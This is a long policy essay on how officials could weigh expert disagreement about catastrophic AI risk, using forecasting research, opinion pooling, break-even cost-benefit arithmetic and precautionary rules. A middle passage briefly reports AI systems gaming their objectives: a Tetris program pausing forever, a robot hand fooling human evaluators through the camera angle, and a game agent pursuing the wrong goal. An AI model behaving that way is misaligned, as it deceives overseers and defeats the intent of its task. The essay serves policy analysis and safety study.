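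AI researchers had no such record on AGI. Their early forecasts of human-level machines had failed, and most of the later ones were for dates that had not yet arrived. People who said "not yet" had been right every year since 1956, but someone who knew nothing about AI could have said the same. Goldman is most impressed by correct answers to questions with a huge number of possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will cure a patient. By 2022, some shorter-term forecasts could be checked, and the results favored the skeptics on self-driving cars but not on mathematics tests.

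### What the skeptics were experts in

To judge the risk from superintelligence, an official needed to know what existing systems could do, how quickly they would improve, whether a much more capable system would resist correction, and whether companies and governments would stop it in time. People who built AI systems were the best authorities on existing ones. They also had knowledge relevant to predicting progress, but forecasting is a separate skill.

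The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether expert knowledge makes people good forecasters. He collected more than 82,000 predictions over about 20 years from 284 experts in politics, academia, business and journalism, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. The experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience. Jason Collins's blog post *Expert Political judgment* reports that they did barely better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes a one-third chance. They beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates but were no more accurate inside their own fields than outside them.

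The experts Tetlock studied were also overconfident. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), he said that events the experts considered 90 percent likely happened only about 70 percent of the time. He divided forecasters into "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many, and found that the foxes were more accurate. Television producers tend to prefer hedgehogs because they sound confident. Tetlock describes both doomsayers and optimists as types of hedgehog, so his finding is a reason to discount confident predictions of catastrophe as well as confident dismissals.

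Tetlock studied political experts. AI researchers might be better at predicting their own technology than political scientists are at predicting coups, but too few AI researchers had recorded forecasts for anyone to check. Tetlock's results are most relevant to predicting how companies and governments would respond, where a computer scientist has no obvious advantage over any other well-informed person.

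Officials could still have learned from experts. Tetlock thinks experts are very good at asking insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options. An official could therefore have relied on Russell to explain how control might fail, and on Brooks to explain what existing machines lacked, without treating either man's confidence as a measure of how likely that failure was.

The US government also had access to people who studied forecasting. In 2011 IARPA, the intelligence research agency, began a series of forecasting tournaments much larger than Tetlock's earlier ones. His team took part, and he concluded that it was possible to identify good forecasters and train people to forecast better. The National Science and Technology Council could have asked such forecasters to predict AI milestones over the next few years. Scoring those predictions would have shown which researchers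 understood the pace of progress, whereas nobody could have scored forecasts about the 2040s in time to help.

### When equals disagree

Even a careful official might have found no good reason to trust one side more than the other. Philosophers call two people peers on a question if they know the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Philosophers disagree about what peers should do when they reach different conclusions.

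In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends the "equal weight view", that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. David Christensen, who takes a similar position, gives the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should become much less confident in their answers. Elga adds that people who reject equal weight could come to believe they were better judges than their advisers just by counting their disagreements.

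According to the equal weight view, two peers who assign different probabilities to a claim should meet halfway. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly 2011) gives the example of an agnostic who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that God exists and an atheist who thinks there is a 10 percent chance. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 30 percent. Kelly rejects this. In his "total evidence view", what people should believe depends on the original evidence as well as on who believes what. If one forecaster reads the weather data correctly and another misreads it, it is strange to require both to move the same distance. Kelly also objects that the equal weight view would let two people who had both misjudged the evidence make their beliefs reasonable just by agreeing.

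These philosophers were mostly asking what the disputants should do, but an official listening to Brooks and Russell had no considered opinion of his own. On Elga's view, he should have settled somewhere between them if he regarded them as peers, while on Kelly's he should have asked which of them had judged the evidence better. His own assessment could properly move him toward one side when he could follow the argument, as with the robot vacuum cleaner. Otherwise he had little to go on except the experts' opinions, so Kelly's advice would have led him to nearly the same place as Elga's. Neither view supports adopting one side's conclusion in full just because its supporters are eminent.

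Elga also considers complete deference to an adviser, whom he calls a guru. Roughly, you should believe what you expect your guru would believe if she had your extra evidence. An official in 2021 who deferred to an expert's 2016 opinion should have asked what that expert would have thought after seeing GPT-3, rather than just repeating the old opinion.

### Four experts and one number

An official who has decided whose opinions count may still need a rule for combining them into a single probability. In an invented example, four experts estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at 0, 1, 9 and 46 percent. The wide spread is modeled on the answers to the 2022 survey of researchers.

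The mean of the four answers is their sum divided by four. The median is halfway between the two middle answers. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of all four.

| Rule | Combined probability | If the most worried expert said 96% instead |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14% | 26.5% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |

The geometric mean is zero because anything multiplied by zero is zero, so one expert who answers zero overrides all the others. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) therefore allows this rule only when nobody answers zero. An official might assume that the first expert meant some very small number, but the result then depends on which number. If she meant 1 in 1,000, the combined probability is 2.9 percent, after rescaling so that the chances of catastrophe and no catastrophe add up to 100 percent. If she meant 1 in a million,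 it is about 0.5 percent. The arithmetic mean stays at 14 percent in both cases.

The geometric mean has the advantage, though, of giving the same answer whether an official pools the experts' opinions before or after updating on new evidence, as long as nobody answers zero. With simple averaging, the order matters. Suppose all four experts learn of a result that they agree is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. An official who averages their original opinions and then updates the average gets 33 percent. If the experts update first and he averages their new opinions, he gets 24 percent.

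Dietrich and List think that averaging people's opinions can be justified as a fair way to represent them, but not as the best use of their evidence. They also argue that if experts base their opinions on separate private evidence, the group may know more than any member. If four people each reach 90 percent confidence from different evidence, together they should be more than 90 percent confident. This matters less for AI, because researchers had mostly read the same published work.

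An official could also defend the mean by assuming that one of the four experts has the right probability and that he has no idea which. The chance of a catastrophe is then exactly 14 percent. But one extreme answer can dominate the mean, and the most worried expert contributes 11.5 of those 14 points. The median protects against this, but it would not change even if she became almost certain of disaster.

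The most defensible practice is to publish all the answers with both the mean and the median, and check whether the conclusion depends on which average is used. In this example it doesn't, if the official only needs to know whether the experts consider the danger negligible. The official would still have to decide what to do about a danger of 5 or 14 percent. *Opinion Pooling* also discusses pooling with imprecise probabilities, which lets an official keep a range instead of a single number, but a range from 0 to 46 percent would leave many decisions open.

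Picking one "representative" expert is much harder to defend. An official who invited one of the four at random would have an even chance of hearing 1 percent or less, and might report that experts saw almost no danger. None of the four believes 5 or 14 percent, so even an honest choice of witness would hide how much the experts disagree.

Which experts the official includes can matter more than how the official averages their answers. Suppose the official adds four colleagues of the first expert, all of whom copied her answer of zero. The mean falls from 14 to 7 percent and the median from 5 to 0, although nobody has provided new evidence. Averages are useful only if the official has first dealt with Goldman's problem of copied opinions.

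An official might also want to trust builders more about when AGI will arrive and Russell more about whether people could control it. Dietrich and List show that using different weights for different events in one average can produce inconsistent probabilities. A safer method is to combine opinions about the chance that AGI arrives, separately combine opinions about the chance of disaster if it does, and multiply the two results.

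### Dissenters and cranks

If officials had to take every dissenter seriously, anyone with a frightening theory could influence policy. This is a serious problem for averaging, because one crank who is certain of disaster can raise the average estimate in a group of 100 by almost a full percentage point, which is a lot when the danger is human extinction. Officials therefore need to decide whose dissent counts before they calculate an average.

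Goldman would not tell a layperson to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. He considers how each group forms its beliefs, and he assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions. A crank's position can fail for the same reason, even if it has many followers.

A non-expert can reasonably test a disputed view by asking whether its supporters include people whom opponents consider competent in a relevant subject, whether some of those people reached it independently, and whether its main argument holds up against the best replies. A view that passes deserves some weight, but not necessarily equal weight. If someone had written to the White House in 2016 claiming that a secret superintelligence already controlled the stock market, that claim would have failed all three parts of the test.

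Russell's view passed the test. His colleagues regarded him as a leading AI researcher, and Wiener had made part of the same argument in 1960. The skeptics' published replies had not refuted Russell's argument, although they had raised fair doubts about whether future machines would resemble the ones he described. The skeptics' view of existing systems also passed, so the test does not favor the more alarmed side.

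Officials lack the expertise to judge whether a reply succeeds, but they can often apply the last part of the test by looking at what opponents concede. For example, Etzioni doubted that superintelligence was a threat, but he and AAAI both called for safety research. Biologists do not make concessions of this kind to creationists. An official who read these statements in 2016 could have distinguished Russell's argument from science fiction without knowing whether Russell was right.

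## How small a risk justifies preparation

An official in 2016 who had listened to both sides might have concluded that AI could cause a catastrophe but probably wouldn't. Governments prepare for some unlikely disasters and ignore others, so to decide whether to spend public money on prevention, the official also needed a way to judge when a danger is too unlikely to prepare for. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have proposed several rules for this, and the rules lead to different conclusions about AI.

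### The break-even probability

The simplest rule compares a program's cost with its expected benefit. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe without the program, *L* the loss it would cause, *C* the cost of the program, and *r* the share of the risk that the program removes. The program lowers the probability of catastrophe by *r* × *p*, so its expected benefit is *r* × *p* × *L*. This equals the cost when

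*p* = *C* / (*r* × *L*).

If the official thinks catastrophe is more likely than this, the program is worth its cost.

In an illustrative case, a research program costs $1 billion over ten years and removes a thousandth of the risk (*r* = 0.1 percent). The catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans, and the official values each life at $10 million, so the loss would be $3.3 quadrillion. A thousandth of that is $3.3 trillion. The break-even probability is therefore $1 billion divided by $3.3 trillion, or about 0.03 percent (1 in 3,300).

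The $10 million figure is close to those US agencies use. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the Department of Transportation valued a life at $11.8 million in 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Agencies get these values mainly from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs.

A loss of $3.3 quadrillion is a reasonable figure even though it is far more than the country owns, because nobody has to pay that amount. The program costs about $3 per American and, at the break-even point, lowers each person's chance of dying by about 1 in 3.3 million. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death should be willing to pay about $3 for that reduction.

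The break-even probability is higher if the catastrophe is far away, because agencies give less weight to future benefits. The White House office that reviews regulations has told them to discount those benefits by 3 and 7 percent a year. For a catastrophe 30 years away, the break-even probability would be about 0.07 percent at the lower rate and 0.23 percent at the higher one.

An official who gave AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, and a 10 percent chance of causing disaster if it did, would have put the risk at 0.5 percent, well above all these thresholds. An official with the same view of timing would have had to put the chance of disaster from AGI below 0.6 percent to bring the risk below 0.03 percent. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed the most-cited researchers in 2013, the average answer for existential catastrophe was 8 percent. An official in 2016 could reasonably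 have thought that figure much too high, but had little evidence that it was more than ten times too high.

Shulman and Thornley made a similar calculation for a much larger program against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They assumed that $400 billion would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. This would save an average of 181,500 American lives, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7 percent. They thought AI safety and governance might account for up to $10 billion of the cost. On the same cautious assumptions, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

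Shulman and Thornley's weakest number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction. They defended it by imagining a huge set of worlds that fit the evidence and judging it plausible that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. They took their estimates of AI risk from Ord, Carlsmith and the 2022 survey of researchers, so an official could have used the same estimates in late 2022 but not in 2016.

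### Whether early work could help

A skeptic could accept every other number in the $1 billion example and still reject the program by disputing *r*, since researchers might have spent the money making the wrong kind of machine safe. If *r* is zero, the program is a waste no matter how likely disaster is. If *r* is negative, the program makes disaster more likely, and it does the most damage if the danger is as great as the worriers believe.

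*r* could plausibly be negative. Research on controlling AI can make it more useful and so bring powerful systems closer. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a program could learn a task from people's judgments of its behavior. They saw this partly as a way to give machines goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the same approach to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. A government's public alarm about superintelligence could also persuade its rivals that the technology was worth racing to build.

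A small change of opinion about the research can matter more than a tenfold disagreement about the danger. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the program removes 1 percent of the risk, a 5 percent chance that it increases it by 1 percent, and an 85 percent chance that it does nothing. On average *r* is 0.05 percent, and the break-even probability of disaster is about 0.06 percent. If the official puts the chance of an increase at 10 percent instead of 5, the average falls to zero and no probability of disaster justifies the program.

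Doubts about *r* may also explain why most researchers in the 2016 survey took Russell's problem seriously but thought other AI research was more valuable. By 2022 only a minority ranked other research higher.

One likely reason is that researchers had more misbehaving systems to study. Shulman and Thornley mention a 2013 program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and a simulated robot hand from 2017 that used the camera angle to make human evaluators think it had done its task. In 2022 researchers described a program that had learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin, the program skillfully went to the right anyway. All three failures were harmless, but researchers could test possible remedies on systems like these.

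An official in 2016 had some reason to think *r* was positive, because AAAI and MIRI both asked for safety research even though they disagreed about the danger. This supports a small program better than a large one, since there were few researchers to hire and few experiments ready to run. By late 2022 it was much harder to argue that such research would achieve nothing, but a skeptic could still argue that it would do harm, especially after ChatGPT showed how valuable a more obedient system could be.

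### Paying for information

Monitoring can be worth its cost even when regulation is not. Suppose strict controls on AI would cost $100 billion in lost products and delayed research. An official thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the controls are needed, in which case they would prevent $5 trillion in harm. On average they would prevent $50 billion in harm, half their cost, so the official should not impose them.

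Now suppose monitoring would reveal in time whether the danger was real. The government could then impose the controls only if they were needed, for an average gain of 1 percent of $4.9 trillion, or $49 billion. This is the value of perfect information, the most the government should pay for monitoring. Real monitoring would be far less reliable. If it detected a real danger only one time in ten, and raised a false alarm 2 percent of the time when there was none, it would be worth about $2.9 billion. That is still much more than a small monitoring office would cost.

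Information is worth paying for only if it arrives in time and can change what someone does. The National Science and Technology Council's plan to watch for milestones included no response to them, so it could have been cheap and still worth little. By late 2022, GPT-3 and the surprising MATH scores had made it less likely that milestones would give years of warning. Watching alone was therefore less useful, and governments had more reason to decide in advance how to respond.

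The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, compares this kind of preparation to buying a financial option. He argues that if a possible harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how likely or how large it is, they should pay something now to be able to prevent it later. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018), he calls the payment a premium for keeping flexibility while new information comes in. A government buys this kind of option when it employs staff who know how to test AI systems.

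But slowing AI down can also cause irreversible losses, for example if patients die waiting for a treatment that AI would have helped to find. Option value is therefore a good argument for monitoring AI and building expertise, which leave both courses open, but a less clear argument for halting development.

### Precautionary principles

Environmental law takes a different approach to uncertain dangers, the precautionary principle, which is roughly "better safe than sorry." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, from a United Nations conference, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread statement goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

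The Rio version would have supported safety research in 2016 if the research was cost-effective, but whether it was depends on *r*, which is in dispute. The Wingspread version would have required DeepMind and OpenAI to show that their work would not end in disaster, which nobody could have shown about machines that did not exist.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejected strong versions of the principle because "every step, including inaction, creates a risk". They forbid both regulating and not regulating, and so are "literally paralyzing". In *A Concluding Note*, from his book *Laws of Fear* (2005), he gave the 2003 war against Iraq as an example of a precaution that could turn out to increase risk. The same objection applies to strict limits on AI, which might delay medical research or let a country that cared less about safety take the lead. An official who thinks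 the principle clearly favors such limits is probably considering only the most vivid danger.

Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, supported some precautions. He wrote that it makes sense to spend money to prevent "a small chance of complete disaster". *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) argues for special care with worst cases because people sometimes fail to appreciate how much an unlikely catastrophe matters, and because politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Both reasons apply to AI in 2016, so his work offers little support for doing nothing.

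The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004), writing about climate change, tried to save the principle by restricting it. He began with maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin is often much too cautious. It favors a bet that pays $7 or $6 over one that pays $15 or $5, even if the $5 result is very unlikely. Gardiner would use it only when people have good reason to doubt the probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, and face an unacceptable outcome if they choose otherwise. In a 2006 paper, he added that the threat must be realistic.

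The AI case met some of these conditions. Officials had good reason to doubt every published probability, and human extinction is clearly unacceptable. Researchers disagreed in 2016 about whether the threat was realistic, although Russell had described a mechanism for it that his critics had not refuted. GPT-3 strengthened the case in 2020 by showing that one system could learn many kinds of work. Gardiner observed that critics who think they are attacking the principle are often arguing that its conditions don't hold. Skeptics who called superintelligence science fiction were doing this, since they were denying that the threat was realistic.

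Whether the condition about gains is met depends on the policy. For climate change, Gardiner cited estimates that stabilizing emissions would cost about 2 percent of world production, and thought people might care little about that loss compared with a possible catastrophe. A government that funded safety research would give up even less. But a halt to AI development would have deprived sick people and poor countries of benefits they care about a great deal, so it would not have met the condition in 2016 or 2022.

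Maximin works best when the cautious option guarantees a tolerable result, which safety research does not. Because the research might fail, the worst outcome with it is the same catastrophe as without it, plus the cost of the research. Only a ban that worked everywhere could have ruled out the catastrophe, and it would have meant giving up the benefits of AI. Strictly applied, Gardiner's principle therefore justified neither policy.

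### Rules that do without a single probability

The table shows the problem in made-up units, with a program that costs 1 and a disaster that costs 1,000.

| | Program prevents disaster | Disaster happens anyway | No danger | Program causes disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the program | −1 | −1,001 | −1 | −1,001 |
| Do nothing | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The worst result of funding the program is −1,001 and the worst result of doing nothing is −1,000, so an official who follows maximin does nothing. This would be true even without the last column. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a chemical might save a dying lake but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Someone who follows maximin would not add the chemical, because the worst outcome is to add it and lose the lake anyway.

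Another rule, minimax regret, picks the choice with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best alternative. Suppose the official ignores the last column, in which safety research causes the disaster. The maximum regret is then 1 unit for funding the program, which is what it costs, and 999 for doing nothing, so the official should clearly fund it. Including the last column raises the maximum regret for funding to 1,001, which makes doing nothing the better choice, however far-fetched it is that safety research would cause the disaster.

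Neither rule uses probabilities, which is a serious defect when the technology is changing quickly. An official who relied on either one would have made the same decision in 2022 as in 2016, unless GPT-3 had been a reason to add or remove a column in the decision table.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that uses a range of probabilities, called maxmin expected utility. The official lists every set of probabilities that seems reasonable, works out the average result of each option under each set, and judges the option by its lowest average. In the research example, the lowest average comes from combining the highest reasonable probability of disaster with the lowest reasonable value of *r*. The official should therefore fund the program if

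*p*<sub>max</sub> × *r*<sub>min</sub> × *L* > *C*.

Suppose the reasonable values of *p* run from 0.01 to 10 percent and those of *r* from 0.01 to 1 percent. The left side is then 10 percent of 0.01 percent of $3.3 quadrillion, or $33 billion, so a program costing $1 billion passes easily. If zero is also a reasonable value of *r*, the left side is zero and the program fails. Under this rule, doubt about the danger is a reason to act, but doubt about the remedy is a reason not to.

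In 2016 a cautious official could not easily have ruled out that early research would do nothing, so Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would have favored waiting. In late 2022 its recommendation depended on whether the official still took seriously the possibility that safety research was useless or harmful. The rule's weakness is that one extreme opinion can determine the result, and the official has to decide which opinions are reasonable before applying the rule.

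In the early 2000s, Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed a more practical approach called robust decision making. Analysts use computer models to test each of a few possible plans in hundreds or thousands of imagined futures. They look for the conditions in which a plan fails badly, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. They want a plan that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

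An official could have made a rough comparison of policies on paper in 2016. Doing nothing would fail if AGI came soon and was hard to control. Broad restrictions would fail if AGI was distant or easy to control, because people would lose the benefits for no reason. Monitoring alone would fail if progress was sudden. A plan that combined monitoring with some safety research and agreed steps to take if AI improved faster than expected would fail in fewer cases, mainly if the research backfired or the warning came too late. By late 2022, the official would have had to give more attention to the possibility of sudden progress, and would have had reason to start preparing some of the agreed steps immediately.

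The method works well for something like a city's water supply, where engineers have good models of rivers and reservoirs. Nobody had a comparable model of AGI, so the results would have depended heavily on which futures the analysts imagined.

### Pascal's mugging

Critics of expected value often object that it lets tiny probabilities of huge losses dominate every choice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with a story about a mugger who has forgotten his weapon, so he asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, so the mugger increases the reward until it outweighs the improbability. If Pascal always maximizes expected value, he has to hand over the wallet.

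The same reasoning can apply to AI if the loss includes everyone who might ever live. There could be so many future people that almost any chance of saving them would justify almost any sacrifice today. Shulman and Thornley think governments should not use this argument, because it would require extreme sacrifices that most voters would reject. They count only ordinary benefits and still find that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes.

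The $1 billion example has the same protection because it counts only the lives of Americans alive at the time. A crank's theory with a 1 in a trillion chance of being true could justify spending at most $3,300, even if the money would remove the whole danger. A 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe is also not tiny by insurance standards.

The Pascal's mugging objection still has some force against the AI program. At the break-even point, the $1 billion has only about a 1 in 3.3 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and otherwise it saves nobody. A road safety program can lower each driver's risk by a similarly small amount, but over millions of drivers it will almost certainly save some lives. Someone who distrusts very long odds can therefore support the road program and oppose the AI program, even if both have the same expected value. With a 0.5 percent risk and an *r* of 1 percent, the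 chance that the AI program prevents a catastrophe rises to 1 in 20,000, which is easier to take seriously. The case for preparation is much less vulnerable to the objection if it doesn't depend on the smallest probability that passes the test.

### Estimates that nobody can check

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that officials should not use estimates of extinction risk. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident because they have records of many similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to extinction by AI. Researchers also have no theory of AI that would let them calculate the chance, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers".

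In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, AI experts and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median general forecaster gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the general forecasters gave a figure too small to distinguish from zero on the published graph.

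A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate very small risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports a probability below 1 percent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring method, and about a trillion with another.

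This is a strong reason not to choose between estimates of 0.4 and 3 percent. But an official only needs to know whether the probability is above the threshold for a particular decision. Both medians are more than ten times the break-even probability of 0.03 percent, so the disagreement would not have affected the $1 billion program, as long as *r* was 0.1 percent. It would have mattered a great deal for a policy that cost a hundred times as much. Forecasters with estimates near zero could reasonably have opposed both.

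When officials ignore a danger that nobody can measure, they are in practice treating the risk as zero. Farber (2011), in *Uncertainty*, criticizes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for refusing to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental reviews of nuclear facilities because it could not quantify the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most convincing argument is that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to defend their risk estimates. This counts heavily against a ban, but much less against research grants, which restrict nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that governments should act, and they favor policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They are less consistent when they claim that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction,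 because if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to be confident about what would raise it.

### Waiting for evidence

Opponents of AI regulation have often argued that governments should wait for better evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that a lack of evidence is a reason to delay some rules but adopt others. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers work and often require them to record or disclose information, like a requirement for nutrition labels. A government that knows little about a danger may be right to postpone a ban, but it needs disclosure to learn more.

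Casper and two colleagues list 15 measures governments could take to produce evidence, including creating an institute to study AI risks, requiring developers to register their most advanced systems and report serious incidents, and protecting employees who reveal violations. They think these would be light burdens compared with substantive rules. They accept that the evidence might lead to stricter rules later, but argue that this would happen only if it persuaded policymakers.

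They also warn that the evidence available at any time is biased toward dangers that have already occurred. The space shuttle *Challenger* was destroyed on its tenth launch in 1986, after nine successful missions had encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. The absence of an AI catastrophe before 2016 was no more reassuring than those nine missions.

The history that Casper and colleagues rely on is less persuasive. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a climate skeptic who made a similar argument in 1990. But in both cases the warnings turned out to be right. In the 1976 swine flu affair, officials would have done better to wait. The evidence against tobacco in 1965 was also far stronger than the evidence for an AI catastrophe in 2016, so someone who asked for more evidence about AI was not necessarily making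 excuses.

Their argument about process rules doesn't depend on that history. It was harder to apply in 2016, when officials would not have known which systems to register. A voluntary reporting scheme and a small testing team would have been easier to justify then than a legal duty. By late 2022, the scaling laws and GPT-3 had made the size of a training run a workable criterion, and only a handful of companies could afford the largest runs. Governments could have asked those companies to report them without agreeing on the probability of extinction, and officials who were waiting for better evidence would have had some way to get it.

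## What events since 2022 show about the earlier judgment

By late 2026 AI systems could do far more than most forecasters had expected. Concluding from this that officials were wrong to trust the skeptics would be outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person knew when making it. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked subjects to judge a doctor's decision to perform a heart operation with a known risk of death. The subjects thought worse of the decision when the patient died than when the patient survived, although the doctor had known the same facts in both cases.

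Suppose an official in 2016 gave AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. If it arrives in 2030, the estimate may still have been reasonable, because things with a 5 percent chance happen one time in 20. The Council claimed a consensus without citing a survey, and that would still have been a flaw if progress had stalled after ChatGPT.

Later events are useful evidence on some narrower points. When the same people have made many forecasts, the results can show whether they were well calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 10 percent chance happened about 10 percent of the time. Events can also show that a reason someone gave was wrong, even if it was sensible to believe at the time. Governments that have since started to prepare have learned how long preparation takes, which officials in 2016 could only guess.

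### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, and that he no longer did. He gave his reasons to *MIT Technology Review*. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain but contained far more knowledge than any one person has, so he suspected that its way of learning was better than the brain's. Copies of the same network can also learn from different data and share the results immediately, which people can't do.

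Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause work for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4. That August he wrote on his blog that reading about AI safety had convinced him that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. In a TED talk quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said that researchers had expected AI to take decades or centuries, but that it might take only a few years.

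Many of these reasons were available earlier. Engineers could always copy a trained network, and Russell had published *Human Compatible* in 2019. GPT-3 had shown in 2020 that one network could learn many tasks. But the evidence that made these points urgent to Hinton and Bengio came mostly in 2022 and 2023. Hinton has said that a Google model from 2022 impressed him because it could explain why a joke was funny.

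It would therefore be unfair to blame officials in 2016 for missing what Hinton also missed. If they had asked him when AGI would arrive, he would probably have supported the Council's view that it was decades away. But he and Bengio had signed the 2015 letter calling for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial, so officials who deferred to them would still have had a reason to fund that research.

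Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's change of mind is weaker evidence than their fame suggests. They have worked in the same circles for decades, and newspapers are more likely to write about a scientist who changes his mind than one who doesn't. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not change his mind.

### The skeptics in 2026

LeCun still argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. They learn mainly from text, which leaves out most of what a child or even a cat knows about the physical world, and he thinks they can't predict the results of actions well enough to plan. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds systems with "world models" meant to make such predictions. He expects engineers to give these machines goals and built-in limits, and to make them safe gradually, as they did with jet engines.

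LeCun may be right that language models lack something essential, but the machines he wants to build would plan toward objectives, and Russell's argument is about such machines. In 2016, one of the best reasons to doubt that argument was that nobody knew whether the most capable systems would plan. LeCun will remove that reason if he succeeds.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, another longstanding critic, has doubts about AGI but still thought governments should not wait to act. He argues that language models still invent facts and fail on problems unlike those in their training data, and that making them larger will not fix this. But he signed the same open letter as Bengio, and in May 2023 he asked the US Senate to create an agency to regulate AI.

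Other skeptics object to predictions of extinction. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, said scientific claims must be open to disproof. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubted that an AI system could easily produce a deadly virus. He compared the task to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that a much smarter system might trick a person into doing the laboratory work.

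Khlaaf's complaint resembles the one Brooks made in 2017. It now applies less well to the claim that AI systems pursue goals in unintended ways, because researchers can test for this. It still applies to claims about extinction, which nobody can test. Xing gave a good reason to think one route to disaster is less likely, but there may be others.

Skepticism about current methods is common. In a survey that AAAI published in March 2025, 76 percent of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in 2025. Academics were more doubtful than people at the leading laboratories that AI would improve itself explosively, but 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as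 one of the most severe and urgent risks.

### The forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the best record of what careful forecasters believed just before ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Philip Tetlock co-wrote, describes the tournament as a test of whether specialists and generalists could persuade each other. The generalists were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests.

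The 169 participants made forecasts, explained them in writing and revised them in teams over four stages. The organizers paid for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. They could not wait until 2100 to score the long-term forecasts, so they rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would say. The weakness of this method is that someone can know what a group believes without knowing whether the group is right.

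The median superforecaster gave a 2.13 percent chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance. For extinction, the medians were 0.38 and 3 percent, a proportionally larger gap.

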